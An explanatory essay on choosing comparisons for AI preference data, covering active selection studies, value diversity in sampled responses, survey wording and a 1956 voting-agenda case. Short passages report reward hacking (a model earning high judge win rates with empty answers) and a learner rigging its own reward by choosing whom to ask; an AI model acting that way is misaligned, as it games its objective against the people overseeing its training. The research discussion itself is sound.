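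Determinant-based design, also called D-optimal design, comes from statistics. It describes a pair by the list $z$ of differences between the two responses' features. Each answer adds $p(1-p)\,zz^{\mathsf T}$ to a matrix $H$, where $p$ is the predicted win rate. A larger determinant of $H$ means a smaller range of plausible parameter values. Asking about a pair multiplies the determinant by

$$1+p(1-p)\,z^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}z$$

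and the rule picks the pair for which this is largest. The term $z^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}z$ is the current variance of the estimated score gap, so the rule favours pairs whose gap is still uncertain and whose predicted win rate is near 50%.

Other rules select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called DeltaUCB, which picks the pair with the highest plausible chance that one response beats the other. The idea is that a language model learns more from a clear contrast than from two answers of similar quality.

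### Why close calls attract questions

The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Let $g$ be the true score gap between A and B, so that A wins with probability $p=\sigma(g)$. If A wins, the slope of the log-probability of that answer with respect to $g$ is $1-p$. If A loses, the slope is $-p$. Statisticians measure the information in an answer by the average squared slope:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

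In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one answer gives about a pair's score gap is the product of the shares of people who prefer each option. This is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.09 when they split 90–10 and about 0.01 when they split 99–1. An answer about an evenly split pair therefore gives the developer about 2.8 times as much information as an answer about a 90–10 pair. When two score gaps are equally uncertain, an algorithm that seeks the most information chooses the more evenly split pair.

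The same factor appears in expected information gain, which is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$ times the variance of the gap when that variance is small. But the preference for contested pairs can weaken as answers accumulate, because the gaps in lopsided pairs stay uncertain for longer.

An even split can mean that nobody sees much difference between two responses, or that half the population strongly prefers one and half strongly prefers the other. The Bradley–Terry model rates the responses as equal in quality in both cases. An algorithm that picks comparisons with near-even splits may therefore use many of its questions on deep disagreements, even though more answers won't make the two sides agree.

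When the model is misspecified, the fit depends on how often each pair appears, so the scoring rule can change the result.

Take the earlier population in which A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the fitted model puts B first. Now let an algorithm choose every further question:

| Rule for further questions | Pair it keeps asking about | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
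| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | All three | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Smallest predicted gap | A and B | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Largest predicted gap | B and C | 1.80 | 2.94 | 0 |

The last two rows show where the scores end up after very many questions. The smallest-gap rule starts with A and B because their scores are closest. A wins more of these comparisons than the model predicts, so its score rises relative to B's. After about 300 extra comparisons, A and B tie, and then A moves ahead. The largest-gap rule keeps selecting B and C, and B's lead over A grows until the model predicts that B would win 76% of comparisons with A, when the true figure is 45%.

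The annotators are the same in every row, and neither algorithm is designed to favour any option. The determinant rule would have a more moderate effect. Starting from the equal-shares scores, it would assign 39% of the questions to A–B, 36% to A–C and 25% to B–C, and B would still rank first.

In the original three-group cycle, the largest-gap rule can let early luck decide which option ends up first. If A happens to do especially well against B in the first few comparisons, the rule keeps selecting that pair, and A ends up first. A lucky start for B against C would put B first instead.

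Determinant-based design may also make it easier to overlook a preference that everyone shares. In Ge and colleagues' example, everyone preferred a near-copy of a response to the original, but the fitted model ranked the original higher. The two responses differ so little that comparing them adds almost nothing to the determinant, so the rule would almost never select that comparison. The smallest-gap rule would select it early.

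These examples involve a single prompt. Developers usually ask only a few questions per prompt, so any such effect would have to build up through the parameters that prompts share.

### Early tests against random questions

Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with random selection on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. They used 700 artificial labels per robotics task, averaging over five runs, and 5,500 per game, averaging over three. The disagreement rule did worse than random selection on some tasks.

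In the same experiments, updating the pool of candidate clips as the agent's behaviour changed mattered more than how the clips were chosen from that pool, which had mixed effects. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents sometimes learned strange behaviour, because those comparisons didn't cover what the agents did later. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

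### Three results from 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. During training, each model generated several responses per prompt, and AI judges labeled the selected pairs. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. It then picked from those the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score, which DPO calculates from changes in the model's own probabilities. The alternative method picked pairs at random, with the same labeling budget.

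For the 7-billion-parameter model, the GPT-5 family supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its own earlier version:

| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection did worse with all three judges, and with two of them the trained model lost slightly more often than it won. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds instead of 9.

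Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another with random selection, but hardly changed with active selection. However, these averages come from three runs whose results varied enormously. On a different dataset, Llama-3.2-3B kept its accuracy with random selection and lost 9.4 points on average with active selection.

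The judges could also be badly wrong. In one training run, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Choosing better comparisons can't help much if the judge rates empty responses above actual answers.

Melikidze and colleagues found large gains with a different set-up. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 open models from 12 families. A set of small neural networks estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked two responses, and a judge model scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The one with the higher average became the chosen response.

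They used the resulting data both to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and to train a separate reward model. The table shows how far each improved on its starting score, which was 0.506 for the average of four fine-tuning benchmarks and 0.290 for the reward-model benchmark:

| How the pair was picked | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward-model score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
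| Greatest uncertainty about who wins | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large gap, with some randomness (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always a large model over a tiny one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two large-gap rules produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. The claim that active selection can match standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels is based on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons. The saving is only in labels, because the researchers still generated and scored responses from all 30 models in advance.

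The last row makes it hard to attribute the fine-tuning gains to better knowledge of what people want. That method uses no judge and labels pairs much as the Olmo 3 developers did, always marking a 32-billion-parameter model's response as chosen over a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It had the best fine-tuning result but produced a much worse reward model than random selection did. Its fine-tuning advantage also shrank sharply under two training methods other than DPO, while random selection did well under both when there was plenty of data.

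A large-gap rule may also limit what annotators can contribute. It mostly selects comparisons whose answers the reward model can already predict, so annotators get fewer chances to contradict the model.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, take the opposite approach and look for near-ties. They want a reward model that picks the preferred response in every pair, however small the gap between the two. If the estimated gap is 2 ± 1.5, the preferred response is already clear, even though the size of the gap is very uncertain. If it is 0.1 ± 0.5, either response could be the preferred one. Their simpler method scores each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated gap from its uncertainty. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second scores 0.4, so the method selects the second.

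They prove that this can save many questions. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. A method designed only to shrink the largest uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers, because it keeps querying every pair. Their method needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

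On Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, Zhao and Jun's method predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. They trained only a simple linear scorer on top of a fixed language model, then used it to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Their method did better again, but some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

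However, choosing only near-ties can backfire. In a test with 100 artificial pairs, Zhao and Jun gave 40 pairs small gaps and nearly the same feature difference. The plain smallest-gap rule concentrated on these pairs and learned little about the rest, so it did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

Near-ties also take many answers to settle. Distinguishing a 60–40 split from an even one takes roughly 100 answers, and a 51–49 split takes about 10,000. Those answers are of little use if people barely care which of the two responses they get.

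### Why the results differ

The candidate responses probably explain much of the contrast between the first two studies. Oh and colleagues drew every response from the model they were training, so a prompt's responses may have been much alike. They suggest that such a pool is already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Melikidze and colleagues drew from 30 models of very different quality, which gives a selection rule more variation to choose from. Both groups favoured large gaps, so that preference can't explain the difference by itself. But they measured the gaps differently, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active method.

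Which comparisons are most useful also depends on the goal. An evenly split pair helps estimate a score gap, but it gives conflicting training signals to a language model learning which response to imitate. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, prove a related result about how much the predicted win rate varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. If every pair is close to 50–50, this variance is near zero, and training on the prompt with DPO can change the model only slightly. Most responses to "Are you an AI assistant?" are minor variations on yes, so its variance is low. "How to hack a computer?" produces both refusals and harmful instructions, so some pairs have a clear winner.

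Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. So Zhao and Jun can be right that near-ties help a reward model predict which response wins, and Melikidze and colleagues can also be right that clear contrasts help a language model improve.

These experiments don't show what happens in the largest systems, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Active selection might help less when a model already writes consistently good answers, but the model's remaining mistakes might also be so rare that random questions would miss them.

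### Reliability that comes from the pairing

Schools and exam boards have used a similar method to grade essays. In adaptive comparative judgment, teachers see two essays at a time and pick the better one. The software tends to pair essays that seem close in quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* describes a version that runs in a web browser and fits a model of the same form as Bradley–Terry.

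Researchers usually judge the resulting ranking by a reliability statistic:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance of the scores}-\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found in simulations that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate reliability estimates. A reliability of 0.8 should mean that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays, but they got values above 0.8 even from random data, which contained no real differences.

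A likely reason is that adaptive pairing preserves the effect of early luck. Suppose all the essays are equally good and one wins its first few comparisons by chance. The software then pairs it with other lucky essays. It wins about half of these comparisons, but its score stays high because its opponents are highly rated. Random opponents would have brought its score back towards the middle. The underlying problem, which Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, is that the observations are no longer independent because the algorithm chooses pairs based on earlier results.

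*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, a later account of the method's development, also traces the problem to the adaptive component. But in Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave the most accurate rankings when judges made few or moderate errors, so adaptive rankings aren't always worse, despite Bramley and Wheadon's finding. Jayasinghe and colleagues' algorithm also chooses some comparisons at random to guarantee that the scores eventually converge on the right values.

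If an algorithm chose the comparisons in a preference dataset, a reward model can look more dependable on those comparisons than it is. A separate random sample of pairs would test the model more fairly and could also reveal a misleading gap in the comparisons the algorithm chose.

### A learner that chooses whom to ask

The algorithms above choose questions to learn from the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that also tries to score as high as possible under whatever reward function it ends up learning. Such a learner can score higher by choosing questions that lead it to an easier goal.

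In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother guarantees the easier goal. The child has in effect chosen the answer, even though either parent would answer honestly.

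Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the expected learned reward is the same whatever the learner does. Otherwise the process is riggable. Whether the child's process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Riggable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
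| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin flip | 50% | 50% | No |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 50% | 50% | No |
| The mother favours banking and the father medicine | 100% | 0% | Yes |

They also define a stronger condition, calling a process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward and asking questions only reveals it. The first row of the table meets this condition because both parents would give the same answer. The second row doesn't because the parents may disagree, in which case the child's goal depends on which parent the child asked.

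Rigging can lead to odd behaviour. In a small simulated world, a software agent could collect money or a stethoscope and ask either parent which one to go for. When it could already predict that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her before taking the money, which reduced its reward and gave it no new information. If it could predict that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, because without an answer its learning process still gave "banker" a 50% chance of being right.

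Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened under a default course of action, such as going straight to the mother. The agent could still ask the father, but doing so would no longer change its goal. Someone has to choose the default, however, and in this example that person decides that the mother's opinion counts.

### Why a Bayesian learner can't expect to persuade itself

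A Bayesian learner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that most people prefer cautious answers. It can ask a question to which a randomly chosen person would say yes 80% of the time if this is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The learner therefore expects a yes with probability

$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6$$

A yes would raise its belief to 80%, and a no would lower it to 30%. The average of these, weighted by how likely each answer is, is $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3$, or 60% again. A more informative question would move the belief further in both directions, but the average would still be 60%. In general,

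$$\sum_{\text{answers}}P(\text{answer})\,P(\text{claim}\mid\text{answer})=P(\text{claim})$$

so no choice of question can make the learner expect its belief to move in a particular direction. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The child in the riggable case breaks the rule by treating a predictable answer as new information. A Bayesian child who already knew the mother would say "banker" would learn nothing from hearing it.

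However, this result holds only relative to the learner's own expectations. In the example with A, B and C, a learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model expects A to win 39% of comparisons with B, so it doesn't expect more questions about the pair to raise A's score. Someone who knows that A actually wins 55% can predict that they will, and can steer the learner by asking them. Because the model is misspecified here, more answers can make the shift in A's score permanent.

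None of the query-selection rules in the 2026 studies is designed to produce a particular reward. The risk of deliberate rigging is greater when the same system chooses the questions and benefits from the answers. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the agent produced the clips that people judged, but its only training reward was the predictor's current score.

### Whose preferences win

The tests of active selection measured benchmark scores, win rates or prediction accuracy, but none recorded which people got the responses they preferred. In most cases, the labels also could not show any disagreement. When Christiano and colleagues compared active selection with random questions, they took the labels directly from each task's true reward. Melikidze and colleagues used one judge model, and Zhao and Jun's real dataset had one fixed answer for each pair.

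The main experiments in *LEMUR* (2026) use simulated teachers with conflicting preferences. Asking about the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest improvement over random selection, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more. But this comparison measured overall performance, so it doesn't show whether the selection rule favoured one teacher over another.

A direct test would use groups whose preferences the researchers already know. The researchers would give each selection rule the same candidates and labeling budget, then measure how satisfied each group was with the trained model. In the example with A, B and C, the smallest-gap rule gives first place to the response that 55% of people like best and 45% like least. The largest-gap rule gives first place to a response that 95% of people rank first or second.

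## Experiments that change which responses people can choose from

An algorithm that selects comparisons can only use responses that already exist. If a popular kind of response is missing, annotators can't pick it, and no way of pairing the other responses will reveal how many people wanted it. Pollsters have the same problem when they ask people to choose from a list.

### Five issues on a list

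After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some voters heard five issues in random order and were free to name a different one. Others answered in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports the results:

| Answer | With the list | In their own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
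| An issue that wasn't on the list | 8% | 43% |
| One of the other four issues, or no answer | 34% | 22% |

The list took away most of the support for issues that weren't on it, even though voters could still name them. Among voters who named one of the five listed issues, the economy's share hardly changed, at 61% without the list and 63% with it. So voters whose issue was missing seem to have divided among the five in about the same proportions as everyone else. A pollster who used only the list could have ranked those five issues correctly without learning that 43% of voters would have named something else.

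How a list describes an option also matters. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the question offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, 52% chose it and 33% chose domestic policy. A developer makes a similar choice when picking one cautious answer to represent all the cautious answers a chatbot could give.

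Pollsters still influence the results of open questions because they have to sort the answers. In KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, Medicare was statistically tied for second place on a list of issues that voters rated one by one. When asked an open question about the main factor in their vote, only 3% named Medicare, and KFF counted them under health care. Part of the gap arises because voters could rate many issues as extremely important but name only one as the main factor.

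### Four answers that say the same thing

In preference data, a language model usually writes the responses that annotators choose between. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, annotators' choices can't reveal that difference.

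To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, used two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

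The survey covered 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. Every prompt came with four responses. Two took opposite sides of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0.

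People's average scores varied widely within every country, but the five countries looked similar. Most people averaged near the middle, which is hard to interpret because someone who always picks the balanced response averages 0.5, and so does someone who picks each extreme half the time. Pollsters have long known that offering a middle option can affect people's answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews this effect among others.

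The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and a judge built on GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models averaged on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models' scores matched only 41% of the human scores, even under a lenient rule that counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

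The 41% also depends on which choices the researchers counted. They left out every choice of the Llama default, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. They did this because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other responses, which gave that side two of the four places. With those choices included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though many people in every country still lean towards survival values. The study's own results therefore depend partly on which options it offered. Most American choices went to an ordinary model answer, so the 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% of people are disappointed with the models.

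The evidence about the sampled responses avoids this problem. Developers commonly sample each candidate independently, with some randomness in the wording. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled this way included one that favoured traditional values, and 30% included one that favoured survival values. (Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues say that such answers were missing 60–80% of the time, which doesn't quite fit the 85% and 70% these averages imply.) Increasing the randomness didn't reliably make them more common, because it varied the words more than the values. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's sampled replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

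Sampling more responses would be a slow way to increase coverage. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage from four responses would mean a chance of about 4% for each. A developer would then need to sample about 23 responses per prompt to get at least one traditional response 60% of the time. The real number would be higher because some prompts almost never produce one.

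The 21 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may be different for current ones.

### Asking for differences

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four responses together, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Independent draws don't have this effect, because the model writes each response without seeing the others.

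Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user now ranged from a defence of slowing down to a suggestion to try the task for five minutes.

The researchers next tested whether better coverage changes what a model learns. They took about 6,000 prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations about values, and made three versions of the data. In the first, Llama 3.3 wrote four independent responses to each prompt. The second kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama 3.3 wrote four deliberately different responses. The GPT-4o judge then picked whichever response best fitted one chosen value, and the researchers trained a model on those picks.

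The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge looking for the chosen value preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means that training had no effect.

| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately different responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
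| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for differences, presumably because the 21 models mostly agreed with one another. When all four responses express the same values, the judge has no basis for choosing among them. The researchers broke ties arbitrarily, so many of the labels must have been close to random. Guo and colleagues' finding that DPO learns little from prompts with evenly matched responses is consistent with this explanation.

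Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from near chance to around 70–90% for the methods that retrain the model. That slightly overstates the improvement, because deliberately different responses gave win rates of only 55–70% for secular-rational values. The gain was also smaller when the researchers showed a model ten examples of preferred responses instead of retraining it. In one such case, with the 8-billion-parameter model and survival values, the deliberately different examples did worse than those from 21 models (43% compared with 49%).

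### One judge for both jobs

The same AI judge labelled the training data and decided whether training had worked. When the researchers labelled 120 pairs by hand, the judge agreed with them 86% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% on survival versus self-expression.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect their main result, because the trained models only had to learn the judge's preferences, whether or not the judge was right about traditional values, and they mostly failed to learn them from independent responses. This is a good defence of the negative result. A single judge with fairly steady preferences both labelled the training data and scored the trained models, which is about the easiest setup for a model to learn from. Real annotators disagree with each other and care about many things at once, so they would probably be harder to learn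 from.

The defence works less well for the improvement. If the judge overrates certain phrases, a model could learn them from the labels and score well for using them. A different judge, or a panel of people, might rate its responses lower. The judge also assessed only one value at a time. A model that wins 81% of comparisons on traditional values might bring religion into a request for productivity tips, which a religious user could find irritating. The researchers acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, partly because they tested only these two dimensions.

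Results from one of the four training methods, a form of reinforcement learning, are especially hard to interpret because it used the judge's verdicts directly as the reward. Some models learned to answer "no" to almost everything. The researchers stopped this by increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model, and they often used a larger penalty with the independent responses than with the deliberately different ones. A larger penalty by itself keeps a win rate closer to 50%. The DPO results in the table don't have this problem because the penalty was the same for all of them.

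### Who decides what counts as different

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different responses and a default one. In later turns, all four were deliberately different. Annotators were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

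The instruction used to generate the responses still limited what annotators could choose. It asked for "diverse values" but left the choice of values to the model. If the developer had asked for diverse lengths or diverse views on taxation, the same annotators would have faced different choices, and the data would have shown different disagreements. The team also told Llama not to write prompts about politics, health or human rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but only the prewritten prompts were designed to show how different people react to the same responses.

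*CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models match the preferences of online communities, defines diversity differently. It builds sets of options from Reddit comments, removing near-duplicates and then requiring each set to include comments of different popularity and emotional tone. A cheerful comment and an angry one might help satisfy that rule even if they agree with each other, while two comments with opposite values but the same tone and popularity would not.

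Asking the language model for varied responses can even change which response the reward model ranks first. In the earlier population where 55% of people prefer A to B, the reward model ranks A first only when C makes up less than a ninth of the pool. If the language model hardly ever writes C without a request for variety, the reward model ranks A first when responses are sampled independently. Asking for one response of each kind raises C's share to a third, and the reward model then ranks B first.

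Annotators could have more say over which responses go into the set. Pew sometimes asks an open question in a pilot study and turns the most common answers into a list of choices. Zhang and colleagues did something similar before their main survey. They showed about 200 people in each country sets of responses and invited anyone who liked none of them to describe a better one. Participants also wrote their own ideal responses to four prompts. The two value dimensions stood out in this exercise, so the researchers focused on them. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers had picked the four value dimensions they started with.

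### Aiming for a particular winner

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who wants a particular item to come first in a ranking built from pairwise comparisons. The attacker can insert comparisons, delete them or reverse their results. The paper proves that an attacker with complete information can produce the desired ranking under two well-known methods, both closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. In its experiments, attackers with incomplete information could also put their chosen item first.

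This result doesn't measure the power of choosing comparisons, because the attacker can also invent answers. The two can be hard to separate in practice. Recall the pair of poems for which 200 annotators chose A and 100 chose B:

| Change to the data | Is every remaining record true? | Can it make B the majority's choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask more randomly chosen annotators about the pair | Yes | No, apart from luck |
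| Leave the pair out | Yes | No, but it hides A's win |
| Delete 101 of the votes for A | Yes | Yes, by 100 to 99 |
| Reverse 51 of the votes for A | No | Yes, by 151 to 149 |

Deleting votes after seeing them is much more powerful than deciding which comparisons to ask about. Choosing comparisons can't put a response first if it loses to everything it is compared with, but deleting votes can, by turning those losses into wins. Unlike forgery, though, deletion couldn't make B win if all 300 people had chosen A.

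Reweighting preference records can have the same effect as deleting them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a method for getting more out of noisy data collected from many sources. The method weights each existing preference record so that the fitted reward model suits a chosen target, and it uses no invented labels. It works on human preference data in a variety of settings. Because each weight applies to a record rather than a pair of responses, it can depend on which response won. A developer could use such weights to favour one group's answers without deleting anyone's.

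An attacker often can't change existing records. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can change the result of a finished match. They therefore study an attacker who only adds made-up comparisons during data collection, without knowing what data will arrive later. A developer, by contrast, can schedule real comparisons in advance and filter the answers afterwards.

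### Changing the question

People can also give different answers when the options stay the same and only the question changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rules beforehand so that differences in taste wouldn't explain the results.

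People can reasonably judge such a clip in at least two ways, by the points earned in it or by the quality of the driving decisions. A vehicle that picks up nearby coins might earn more points than one heading sensibly for the destination if the clip ends before the second vehicle arrives.

Nine people answered each version of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards counting points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced a smaller shift in the intended direction, which could have been due to chance.

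The researchers repeated the experiment with ten people per version, on a grid with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither new wording significantly moved answers in the intended direction. But the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, significantly moved people towards judging the quality of the decisions. So a designer's choice of wording can change people's answers in ways the designer didn't predict.

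These experiments are small. Each person judged many pairs, and the statistical tests appear to treat every judgment as a separate observation, which can make results from nine or ten people look more certain than they are. Training people to judge clips in a particular way had a clearer effect, as did showing the relevant totals next to the clips.

Wording can have large effects in opinion polls. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question mentioned possible US military casualties in the thousands, support was 43%. Wording can matter even when it adds no such information. In 2005, 51% favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide".

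Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that preference labels are better understood as survey answers than as measurements of a fixed preference. They cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. These people were doing more than reporting what they liked, although they weren't reasoning backwards from later comparisons as a strategic committee member would. Annotators may therefore be somewhat less sincere than the committee experiments suggest, especially if they know what their answers are for.

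## What the record of legislatures and referendums shows

In a laboratory, researchers can assign committee members their preferences and then test a second agenda on them. A legislature votes once, and its members have reasons of their own, so showing that an agenda changed a law requires working out how the same members would have voted on options that never came before them. Political scientists have argued for decades about one such case, from the US House of Representatives in 1956.

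### The school bill of 1956

The bill offered the states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment denying the money to any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions. The Court had ruled against segregated schools two years earlier, so the amendment targeted the South. The House adopted it by 225 votes to 192, then defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194.

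William Riker, who did more than anyone to bring game theory into political science, argued that a majority had wanted school aid and lost it through the way the House voted. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells his account, which divides the House into three groups:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
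| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Republicans and northern Democrats prefer the amended bill to the original, northern and southern Democrats prefer the original to no bill, and Republicans and southern Democrats prefer no bill to the amended one. If any two groups can outvote the third, this is the same majority cycle as the one among A, B and C.

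The House voted first on the amendment and then on the bill, amended or not, so "no bill" entered last and would win if members voted sincerely. Northern Democrats could have prevented this by voting against an amendment they liked. The original bill would then have passed, giving them their second choice instead of their last.

Mackie (2003) explains in *Assuming irrational actors* that Riker told the story in more than one way. At first, Riker suggested that either the preferences really formed a cycle or opponents of school aid voted strategically for the amendment to sink the bill. If some Republicans voted for the amendment only to kill the bill, there was no cycle, and the original bill may have been a Condorcet winner.

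Riker later dropped his claim of a natural cycle and revised his estimates of what members wanted. He also had to explain why northern Democrats didn't vote strategically to protect the bill, and he answered that their constituents wouldn't have understood. *Farquharson and Fenno* (Denzau, Riker and Shepsle, 1985) develops this idea by treating each legislator as working in two arenas, the House and the home district. A vote against the amendment might save the bill in the House, but it would look like a vote for segregation to constituents.

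### Did the amendment kill the bill?

Each of these versions requires that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill. The House never voted on that pair, because the amended bill had replaced the original by the final vote.

According to *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006), Krehbiel and Rivers (1990), Gilmour (2001) and Mackie used different methods to challenge Riker's account, but all questioned whether most southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If too few had, "no bill" would have beaten both versions, making it the Condorcet winner, and the amendment would have made no difference to the result.

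The disagreement is about how a fairly small number of members would have voted. In the final vote, 418 members voted, so a bill needed 210 votes to pass. If all 194 supporters of the amended bill would also have supported the original, the original needed 16 more votes from the 224 members who voted against the amended bill.

The House voted on similar bills twice more in the next four years:

| Year | Amendment against segregation | School aid bill |
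| --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | Adopted, 225–192 | Defeated, 194–224 |
| 1957 | Rejected | Killed, 208–203 |
| 1960 | Adopted, 218–181 | Passed, 206–189 |

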